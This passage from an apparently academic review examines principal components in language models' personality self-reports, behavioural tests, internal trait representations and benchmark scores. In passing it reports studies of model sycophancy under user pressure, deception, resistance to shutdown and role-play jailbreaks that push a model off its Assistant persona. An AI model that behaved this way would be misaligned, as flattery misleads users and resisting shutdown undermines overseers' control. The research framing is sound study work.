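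The researchers had matched some factors with traits in advance. The planful factor correlated with conscientiousness at 0.12, and the energetic factor correlated with extraversion at 0.07. The researchers give 0.30 as typical for people, which is just inside the 95% interval for the energetic factor's correlation (about −0.18 to 0.31). The responsible factor correlated with agreeableness at −0.20, the opposite of the expected direction.

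A model could know its own habits well and still produce these results, because the behaviours are only loosely related to the traits, as with saying "Let me check" and extraversion, or announcing the next command and conscientiousness. Contreras avoided human traits and compared models' descriptions of their habits with human ratings, but found hardly more agreement.

#### Experiments with self-reports and tasks

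*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested models on behaviours that psychologists have linked to personality in people. Twelve models completed questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a risk-taking task, models were told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. To test sycophancy, the researchers gave each model a moral dilemma, then repeated it with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer. Other tasks measured stereotyping and how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

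About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of these were in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only Qwen3 235B, with 82% of its associations in that direction, was clearly better than chance.

The design could hardly have produced very different figures for individual models. Each model had 27 runs, three for each combination of three prompts and three temperatures, and the regression adjusted for differences between prompts and temperatures. This left mostly random variation between runs, which would be unrelated across separate conversations even if the model described itself perfectly. Whether models that call themselves cautious take fewer risks than other models is a separate question, and 12 models are too few to answer it well.

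The study's persona experiment avoids this weakness because Han and colleagues changed the self-reports deliberately. Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness, but its sycophancy barely changed with one wording of the instruction and showed a small but significant change with another. Instructions to be self-controlled had no significant effect on risk-taking. A prompt can therefore greatly change a questionnaire score with little effect on related behaviour.

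Answering a questionnaire can also affect how a model behaves later in the same session. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compared tasks done in the same session as the questionnaire with tasks done in a separate one. Levels of sycophancy in Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost reversed between the two. After describing themselves as independent, the models acted independently for the rest of the session. Risk-taking, stereotyping and honesty changed much less. When self-report and behaviour agree within one session, the model may therefore only be staying consistent with what it has just written.

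#### Choices in concrete situations

A model's behaviour can also depend on the role it has been given. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios that each offer two sensible courses of action, such as sorting material into fixed categories first or organising it along the way. The scenarios cover 20 patterns of behaviour, including financial risk-taking, obedience and modesty. In some the model decides for itself, in others it advises a user, and in others it carries out a task.

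The researchers calculated a profile of 20 percentages for each model. When the role stayed the same, profiles from two halves of the scenarios correlated at 0.93 on average. The correlation between profiles from first-person decisions and task work was 0.63. Even the 0.93 correlation is not evidence that models differ. If every model chose the cautious option in 90% of health scenarios and 40% of financial ones, each model's two half-profiles would match other models' profiles as closely as they matched each other.

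Liu and colleagues also report an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between these choices and questionnaire scores for the same patterns. Self-reports could still be informative despite this gap if they rank the models correctly. Correlations across models would show whether they do, but nine models are too few to estimate those correlations precisely.

### Factors in behavioural test scores

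Other researchers have looked for common factors in tests designed to provoke particular behaviour. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often 15 models gave in to a single user who claimed authority and how often to a group of other agents. The two rates shared 31% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.56, which the study attributes to a common susceptibility to pressure. With only 15 models, though, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.83. PCA on these two rates would yield a first component that explains 78% of the variance, compared with 50% for two unrelated scores.

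*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports a much broader test of 24 models, with 904 scenarios on 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, deception, privacy protection and resistance to shutdown. In one scenario, a user claims experience with start-ups to get the model to withdraw valid criticism of a business plan. The researchers scored each response from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary).

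The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. Only the first component passed parallel analysis, with an eigenvalue of 22.28 against a threshold of 5.34. All behaviours had positive loadings on it except self-preservation, whose loading (−0.11) is too small to distinguish from zero with 24 models. Petrova and Burden interpret the component as a general factor of alignment, meaning that models which behave well in one respect tend to behave well in others.

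One model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned all the scores. A judge that forms a good overall impression of a model's writing may give it higher marks for everything, which would produce a general factor, as a response style does in a questionnaire. In a check on 50 scenarios, the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with people's, so they are not arbitrary. But the judge and the people rarely agreed on which specific faults a response contained (agreement was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). A judge that can tell good responses from bad ones but cannot reliably identify their faults would blur the differences between the 37 behaviours.

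Averaging also enlarges the component. Each behaviour's score combines about 24 scenarios, and the scores for different behaviours correlate at 0.54 on average. If scenarios on the same behaviour correlated no more strongly than scenarios on different behaviours, a correlation of only 0.05 between single scenarios would produce that 0.54.

More capable models also scored higher on the general factor. Across the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability benchmarks, the factor correlated with the index at 0.72. Capability therefore accounts for about half of the factor's variance. If capability affected only this component, removing its effect would still leave a first component that explains roughly 40% of the remaining variance. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the behaviours may also go together because developers train for all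 of them at once. In that case the component would describe a real difference between models, but one that reflects how much effort their developers put into safety training. A new training method that improved only honesty could then make honesty vary separately from the other behaviours.

Behaviour in the economic games fits a single dimension less well. Models that cooperate often in the prisoner's dilemma don't demand less when they bargain, which Affonso takes as a sign that cooperation and toughness in negotiation are separate dimensions. The models also differ far more in how often they cooperate (1.5% to 71.5%) than in how often they coordinate (62% to 85%).

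Petrova and Burden had a judge rate every response on a scale from bad to good, so anything that makes a model generally better raises all 37 scores. In the other study, the scores come directly from the moves in the games, and many have no good or bad end.

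## Components of trait representations inside a model

Most of the tables so far have had one row per model. Some researchers instead apply PCA to a table from a single model, where each row is a trait, such as "calm", or a role, such as "poet". The columns are the model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Traits that change these numbers in similar ways have similar rows. The components therefore summarise how one model organises its concepts of personality, not how models differ.

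Zhang and Ma's digital twins suggested that a model knows which traits go together, and activations offer a more direct view of that knowledge.

### Roles and traits in three models

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another model to help draw up a list of 275 roles, from "engineer" to "ghost", and five instructions for playing each one. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model then sorted the answers by whether the model had adopted the role fully, partly (while still calling itself an AI), or not at all.

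The researchers averaged the activations from the middle of the network over all the answers in a group, which gave one vector (a list of numbers) per group. One role could have two groups, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", and so yield two vectors. The researchers dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, subtracted the average of all the vectors from each one, and ran PCA.

They repeated the procedure with 240 traits, this time pairing each instruction to show a trait with one to suppress it. The vector for a trait is the average activation under the instructions to show it minus the average under the instructions to suppress it.

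| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance among roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance among traits | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Activations can't be compared directly between models, because the same position in the activation vector means something different in each. Lu and colleagues therefore measured within each model how closely each role or trait aligned with a component, then correlated these values between models.

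The correlations were above 0.92 for the first role component, which separates fantastical characters such as "bard" and "ghost" from professional ones such as "evaluator" and "consultant". The first trait component, with correlations above 0.81, runs roughly from conscientious to impulsive, although in Llama it is closer to agreeable versus antagonistic. Later role components agree less well. Gemma's third, for instance, is nearly unrelated to the third in either other model.

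#### The Assistant Axis

When the models played no role, their activations lay near the professional end of the first role component. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret this component as similarity to the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train a model to play. They define the Assistant Axis as the average activation without a role minus the average activation across all fully adopted roles. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the first component is above 0.71 in all three models.

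Changing a model's position on the axis changes its behaviour, so the axis is more than a summary of the vectors. When Qwen was instructed to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The researchers also tested role-play jailbreaks, which ask a model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. Preventing the activations of Qwen and Llama from drifting too far from the Assistant end reduced harmful responses to these jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with little effect on capabilities.

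#### How much depends on the list

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, describes this space of roles as remarkably low-dimensional because Gemma has thousands of activations but needs only four components to explain 70% of the variance. A better comparison is with 447, the most components that 448 vectors can have. The structure is still real, since 448 random vectors in a space that large would need more than 200 components to reach 70%.

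The principal components of the role vectors depend on which roles are included. Near-synonyms such as "evaluator", "examiner" and "reviewer" strengthen whichever component they share. Using separate vectors for full and partial role-playing also builds in a contrast between answers that mention being an AI and answers that don't, which is close to what the first component measures. That contrast can't fully explain the first component, because the trait vectors have no such split and their first component also has typical Assistant traits at one end.

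Studies using other lists of traits have found different components. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used personas that included refusal, frustration, cultural identities, and the use of emoji and capital letters. In two smaller models, the first three components reflected how far a persona constrains behaviour, how strongly the model adopts an identity, and writing style.

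The 70% also refers only to variance among the role vectors. In ordinary chat responses, the components of the role space account for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text.

#### The same components before post-training

Lu and colleagues also ran the post-trained Gemma 2 27B's answers through the base version of the model and computed new role vectors from its activations. The first three components of these vectors had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the original components.

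This suggests that the axes come mostly from the text a model first learns from. But both versions processed the same answers, so the test shows only that they represent role-playing similarly when they read it, not that the base model would play the roles in the same way. The study also reports a similarity above 0.99 between the two vectors for each role. That figure is less informative if the researchers calculated it before subtracting the average, because vectors for quite different roles may then also look almost identical.

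### Competence and warmth

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compared the trait vectors of one model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, with people's impressions of fictional characters. The impressions came from an online quiz in which volunteers gave 77 million ratings on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave".

For each scale, the model responded to ten everyday situations while playing characters from both ends. To elicit cunning, for example, the researchers told the model it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. A judge model removed responses that did not clearly show the trait. The researchers then subtracted the average activation for one end of the scale from the average for the other, which produced 385 vectors of 3,584 numbers each.

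The first component, which Geng and colleagues call competence, explains 37% of the variance and separates knowledgeable, diligent and precise from ignorant, lazy and vague. The second, warmth, explains 22% and runs from kind and friendly to cruel and unfriendly. In 1968, psychologists found similar social and intellectual dimensions in people's judgements of which trait words go together. The model's trait concepts also differ along other dimensions, since it takes 21 components to explain 90% of the variance.

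The resemblance to human impressions goes beyond these two components. For every pair of traits, the researchers calculated how similar the two vectors are in the model and how strongly people's ratings on the two traits correlate across characters. Over all 73,920 pairs, these two measures correlated at 0.77. Excluding pairs of near-synonyms lowered the correlation to 0.71.

Part of this agreement may come from the choice of characters. For each scale, the researchers chose the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated characters, using the same human ratings that they later compared with the model. Only 877 characters filled the 3,850 places, so traits that people consider similar often shared characters. The vectors for those traits would then tend to be similar even if the model did not represent how the traits relate. A check without characters suggests that this explains only part of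 the agreement. On 220 traits for which both methods worked, the correlation was 0.78 with characters and 0.64 without them.

An earlier study, *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky, 2024), found a similar pattern in vectors for 179 traits in another model, Llama 3 8B. The first component separates "neglectful" and "irresponsible" from "strategic thinker" and "planner", and the second separates "amiable" and "outgoing" from "unsympathetic" and "loner". These look much like competence and warmth. The study does not report how much of the variance each component explains. The fifth component groups "violent", "murderous" and "sadistic", perhaps because the list contained many traits of that kind.

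These vectors also pick up the traits of characters the model reads about, so they don't describe the model's own personality. Geng and colleagues had Qwen read quotations from 256 characters that they had not used to build the vectors. For each character, they compared the activations with all 385 vectors and correlated the resulting profile with people's ratings. The median correlation was 0.33, and it reached 0.77 for Michael Corleone from *The Godfather* on the traits that matched human impressions best.

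### An earlier study of word probabilities

Researchers can also study a model's trait concepts through the probabilities it assigns to words. Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, gave models 208 personal stories and measured the probability of each of 100 adjectives as a description of the storyteller. Their table has a row for each story and a column for each adjective, and its entries are the logarithms of these probabilities. They subtracted each column's average because models assign a common word such as "introverted" a higher probability than "unenvious" whatever the story. Five components explained 74.3% of the variance, and the researchers matched them with the Big Five.

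The design made this result likely. GPT-4 wrote the stories, following instructions that assigned each author a high or low level of every Big Five trait. The original set covered all 32 combinations equally, so the authors differed in five nearly independent ways. The adjectives also came from a list that a psychologist compiled to mark the Big Five. The study shows that a model can recover an assigned personality from a story, but stories by real people would be a fairer test of whether the five dimensions emerge by themselves.

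The match was also imperfect. "Careless" had the highest loading on the supposed extraversion component, and "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn" had the highest loadings on the supposed openness component.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The 74.3% is almost the same as the 74.0% that five components explained in Plisiecki and colleagues' study of 50 models. This is a coincidence, because the two figures are shares of different things:

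| Study | Rows | Columns | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models | 45 questionnaire scores | 47.1% by one component, 74.0% by five |
| Petrova and Burden | 24 models | 37 behaviour scores | 60.2% by one component |
| Suh and colleagues | 208 stories | 100 adjectives | 74.3% by five components |
| Lu and colleagues | 239 or 240 traits | Activations of one model | 70% by four to seven components |
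| Geng and colleagues | 385 traits | 3,584 activations of one model | 37% by one component, 59% by two |

In the first two studies, the variance is between models. Geng and colleagues examined a single model, so their 37% includes no differences between models. Lu and colleagues examined three models but ran a separate PCA for each.

The percentage of variance a component explains also depends on different choices in the two kinds of analysis. Adding near-synonyms to the list of traits raises the share of the component they have in common, much as counting the same behaviour several times does, even though the model is unchanged. In a table with one row per model, each added row is another model, and the share changes depending on how that model scores.

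The trait vectors keep their original lengths, unlike standardised questionnaire scores, so a trait that changes the activations twice as much as another contributes about four times as much variance. Traits that greatly alter a model's writing can therefore dominate the components.

### Do models differ along the same axes?

Several models organise traits in similar ways, but the axes they share need not be the ones along which the models differ, just as two people can agree on what makes someone tall and still be the same height.

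Suppose that all models share the same trait vectors h and that each model has a default position x, its average activation when it plays no role. A model's score on trait j could then be

sⱼ = hⱼ · x,

which is large when the default position lies far in the direction of the trait. Across models, the covariance between the scores on traits j and k is

hⱼᵀ Σ hₖ,

where Σ contains the variances and covariances of the models' default positions. PCA inside one model uses only the trait vectors and contains no information about Σ.

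In an invented example, the first axis of the trait vectors explains 80% of their variance and the second explains 20%. The models' positions on the two axes are uncorrelated. The same trait vectors then give very different results between models, depending on how far the models spread along each axis:

| Spread of models (standard deviation) | Between-model variance on axis 1 | Between-model variance on axis 2 |
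|---|---|---|
| Equal on both axes | 80% | 20% |
| Twice as large on axis 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Four times as large on axis 2 | 20% | 80% |

The default positions that Lu and colleagues measured make the last two rows plausible. On the first role component, the default lay only 3% of the way in from one end of the roles' range. On the next nine components, it lay between 27% and 50% of the way in. If developers train all their assistants towards the same end, the component that best separates roles could separate models poorly, but three models are too few to tell.

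Some evidence from emotions also counts against the inference. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, computed vectors for 21 emotions in 12 small models and compared the pattern of similarities among them. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B had opposite profiles on a test of compliance. Qwen gave in more easily on questions of knowledge, while Llama followed procedures more consistently. Their emotion patterns still correlated at 0.81, within the range of 0.74 to 0.92 for the five main model families. Evidently, models can organise concepts similarly and still behave differently. But this is one pair of models, and compliance may have little to do with how a model represents emotions.

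#### Placing many models on one axis

A direct test would measure the default positions of many models on a common axis and use them to predict the models' questionnaire scores and behaviour. For example, models at the high end of the Pinocchio dimension, which readily claim an inner life, might be further from the Assistant end of the axis when they answer. The predictions should hold for models from developers left out of the fitting, and they should be more accurate than predictions from model size and release date.

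Building the common axis is the difficult part. One option is to express each model's default as a fraction of the range its own roles cover, as Lu and colleagues did, but a model that plays extreme roles more convincingly has a wider range. If its range is twice as wide as another model's and both defaults are equally far from the end of their ranges, its fraction will be half as large.

The measurements also depend on the prompt and its language. In the conversations that Lu and colleagues simulated, the content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in a model's position on the Assistant Axis. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), a threshold based on English text would classify the default state in each of thirty other languages as too far from the Assistant. Comparing models would therefore require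 giving them all the same prompts in the same language.

A single trait may have several directions inside a model. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models made misaligned with material on code, medicine, finance or sports. The directions for code and medicine overlapped substantially, but the other overlaps were weak. The measurement method can also matter more than the choice of model. Jeong compared vectors from reading about emotions with vectors from writing about them. The two patterns correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B, far below the correlations between different models measured the same way.

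A simpler design would use one model to process the answers of all the others, as Gemma's base model processed the answers of its post-trained version. This would place every answer in the same activation space, and the comparison could include closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see. The positions would describe the character each model presents in its writing, as the processing model represents it, and any bias in the processing model would affect all the scores.

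## Comparison with factors in capability scores

Researchers also apply PCA to benchmark scores, which measure how well models solve tasks such as mathematics problems. The table has the same form as in the questionnaire studies, with one row per model and one column per test, and the first component is again large. Unlike the questionnaire researchers, benchmark researchers also hide some scores and check whether the components can predict them.

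### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses scores on 39 benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Many models still lacked some scores, so Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five nearest neighbours in the data.

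The first component explains about half the variance. All its weights are positive and fairly even. Among the 12 benchmarks with most of the weight, the weights range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics).

The second component has positive weights for tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights for two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and for FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest are from OpenAI, which explains the nickname.

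In a parallel analysis, this second component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI filled gaps in the table using scores from similar models, which makes the result harder to judge. The filled-in scores follow the patterns already in the table and have little noise of their own, so they tend to strengthen those patterns. If the random tables used for comparison had no gaps to fill, the significance threshold was too low.

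Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

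The same ambiguity affects questionnaires. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers may train models both to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. These two separate habits could then form one component because developers instil them together.

### Samples that span years of progress

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a much larger first component than Epoch AI did. It explains 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and science. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because when the scores were shuffled, the first component explained more than 41% of the variance only one time in 20.

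A more serious concern is that benchmark scores may correlate because models improve over time. The 19 models range from Llama 2 to reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, and release date explains between 47% (school arithmetic) and 72% (science) of the variance in a benchmark's scores. If those two benchmarks had nothing in common except improvement over time, they would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. If date explained 60% of the variance in each of five benchmarks and nothing else connected them, the first component would explain (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 68%, of the total variance.

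In a comparison of 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. It also warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose models span a long period. It explains that one benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which benchmarks may well rank differently.

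*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed a linear time trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The first component still explained 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive, so progress over time accounts for only part of the correlation. Differences in size between models released at the same time could account for some of the rest.

He also analysed two periods separately. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% for those released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to models diverging as developers began to specialise. But each period has only seven models, and with a sample that small, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.95. The earlier period was also about twice as long, so a time trend could have inflated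 its figure more.

### Allowing for measurement error

Some benchmarks contain wrong answer keys or require an answer format that certain models handle badly. PCA components include the effects of such errors, while factor analysis separates them from the common factors. The difference is small for a large first component. If 19 tasks all correlate at 0.64, the average in Kearns's data, the first component explains 66% of the variance in PCA, and the first factor explains 64% in factor analysis. Errors can distort smaller components more because these may depend on only one or two tests.

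Kearns fitted factor models to the scores of his 4,395 language models. With the raw scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share, and the next for 16%. He then transformed the scores so that a gain near the top or bottom of the scale counts for more, and added model size as an influence on the factors. With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

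He concludes that the dominant factor had been a proxy for size. Another of his results contradicts this, because transforming the scores without adding size gave practically the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale was enough to break up the dominant factor. The split also depends on rotation, so neither version rules out a general capability. Questionnaire answers can bunch near the ends of their scale, as they did on Contreras's deference scale, so a similar transformation might also break up a general personality component.

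Kearns's full model also predicted withheld tasks somewhat better than PCA, with an average squared error of 1.16 versus 1.47. The improvement was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the error terms, because the full model used model size as well and the PCA used untransformed scores.

### Predicting hidden scores

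Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) ran the broadest test of prediction in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, filling 23% of the table of models and benchmarks. They hid half of each model's scores and estimated them from the rest of the table. Half of the estimates were within 4.6 points of the true score, where most benchmarks are scored from 0 to 100. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, the completed table put them in the right order 92% of the time.

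This also gives a way to choose the number of factors. Adding a factor always raises the share of variance explained, but it makes predictions worse once the extra factor fits noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos got the best predictions with two factors. Four of the five highest-scoring models on their second factor are Claude models, much as in Epoch AI's analysis, but the benchmarks are different. Coding and long-document tasks are at the same end of the factor as the Claude models, while competition mathematics and agentic web search are at the other.

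A harder version of the test used earlier releases and a few of each new model's own scores to predict the scores of 27 models. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. These figures understate the prediction error because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, 40% of the errors are zero by definition, and only a sixth of the real predictions need to have errors below the reported median. The 4.6-point error in the main test isn't affected by this.

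Scores on agent benchmarks are also predictable. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) repeats the test with 54 measures from these benchmarks and reports that one benchmark's scores can predict another's to within 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row of the data combines a model with the software that runs it, so the same model can appear in several rows. Its hidden scores are then easier to predict than those of a new model.

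Accurate predictions don't show why scores correlate, because they would be possible in both of the worlds Epoch AI describes, and a time trend in scores makes them easier. But benchmarks range from answering multiple-choice questions to writing programs that have to run, so a factor that predicts scores across them is very unlikely to be a habit in how models answer.

### Have personality factors passed such a test?

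The equivalent test for the 50-model study would leave out one questionnaire, compute the first component from the other 44 and use it to predict each model's score on the missing one. The published correlations suggest that the component would do well, predicting about half of the variance in a typical questionnaire. Plisiecki and colleagues report a median absolute correlation of 0.73 between a questionnaire and the component. Each questionnaire contributes to the component, but subtracting that contribution lowers a correlation of 0.73 only to about 0.71.

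Unlike the benchmarks, all 45 questionnaires use a numerical rating scale. One of those most strongly correlated with the component (absolute correlation 0.91) is the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, which psychologists use to detect flattering self-descriptions. Its score here is based on the models' own pattern of answers instead of the usual key, so it may not measure quite what it does in people. A response style could still produce successful predictions throughout this battery.

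Answers to one set of questions have predicted answers to another when the format stayed the same, as in the retest with paraphrased and new questions, but not when the format changed. In Contreras's study, models' answers to direct questions did not predict their choices in scenarios and hardly predicted human ratings of their behaviour.

The main behavioural factors passed a different test, in which Zhao and colleagues left out one type of task at a time and compared the loadings. The benchmark test is more demanding because it requires predicting each model's scores on the omitted tasks. The factors would probably predict these scores to some extent, because the researchers had kept only features on which models differed in similar ways across tasks.

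Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor would probably pass as well. Their 37 behaviours correlate at 0.54 on average, so the mean of any 36 should correlate at about 0.73 with the remaining one. Self-preservation would be an exception because it barely loads on the factor. A single judge model assigned all the scores, which could account for part of these correlations.

### Do personality components track capability or release date?

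Several of Zhao and colleagues' behaviour-based factors correlate with release date, and the alignment factor correlates with capability.

The best evidence on self-reports comes from the second sample in the two-dimensional study, where larger post-trained models tended to claim less distress and loss of control (a correlation of −0.42). Release date probably doesn't explain this correlation, but size is only a rough guide to capability.

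Two pairs in the 50-model study fit this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores −7.5 on the Pinocchio dimension while the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 5.5, and GPT-5.4 Pro scores far below GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 is one of the most capable models in the sample and still scores slightly above average, so capability can't be the whole explanation. The paper's main text does not relate the models' scores to capability or release date. The scores are public, so these relationships would be easy to check.

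Even a clear correlation with capability might leave most of the first component unexplained. If capability correlated with it at −0.42, as size did in the other sample, and had no other effect on the questionnaire scores, removing capability's effect would lower the component's share of the variance from 47% to about 42%.

Explanations for why capable models might score lower are conjecture. These models may recognise a personality test more easily and give more flattering answers, as GPT-4 did compared with Llama 2 when it received questions in batches. Or developers may take more care to train their largest models not to claim feelings. Asking models about unflattering statements unrelated to inner life, such as "I leave work unfinished", could help distinguish these explanations. If large models give more flattering answers, they should reject such statements more often than small models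 from the same release. There is no reason to expect that difference from training models not to claim feelings.
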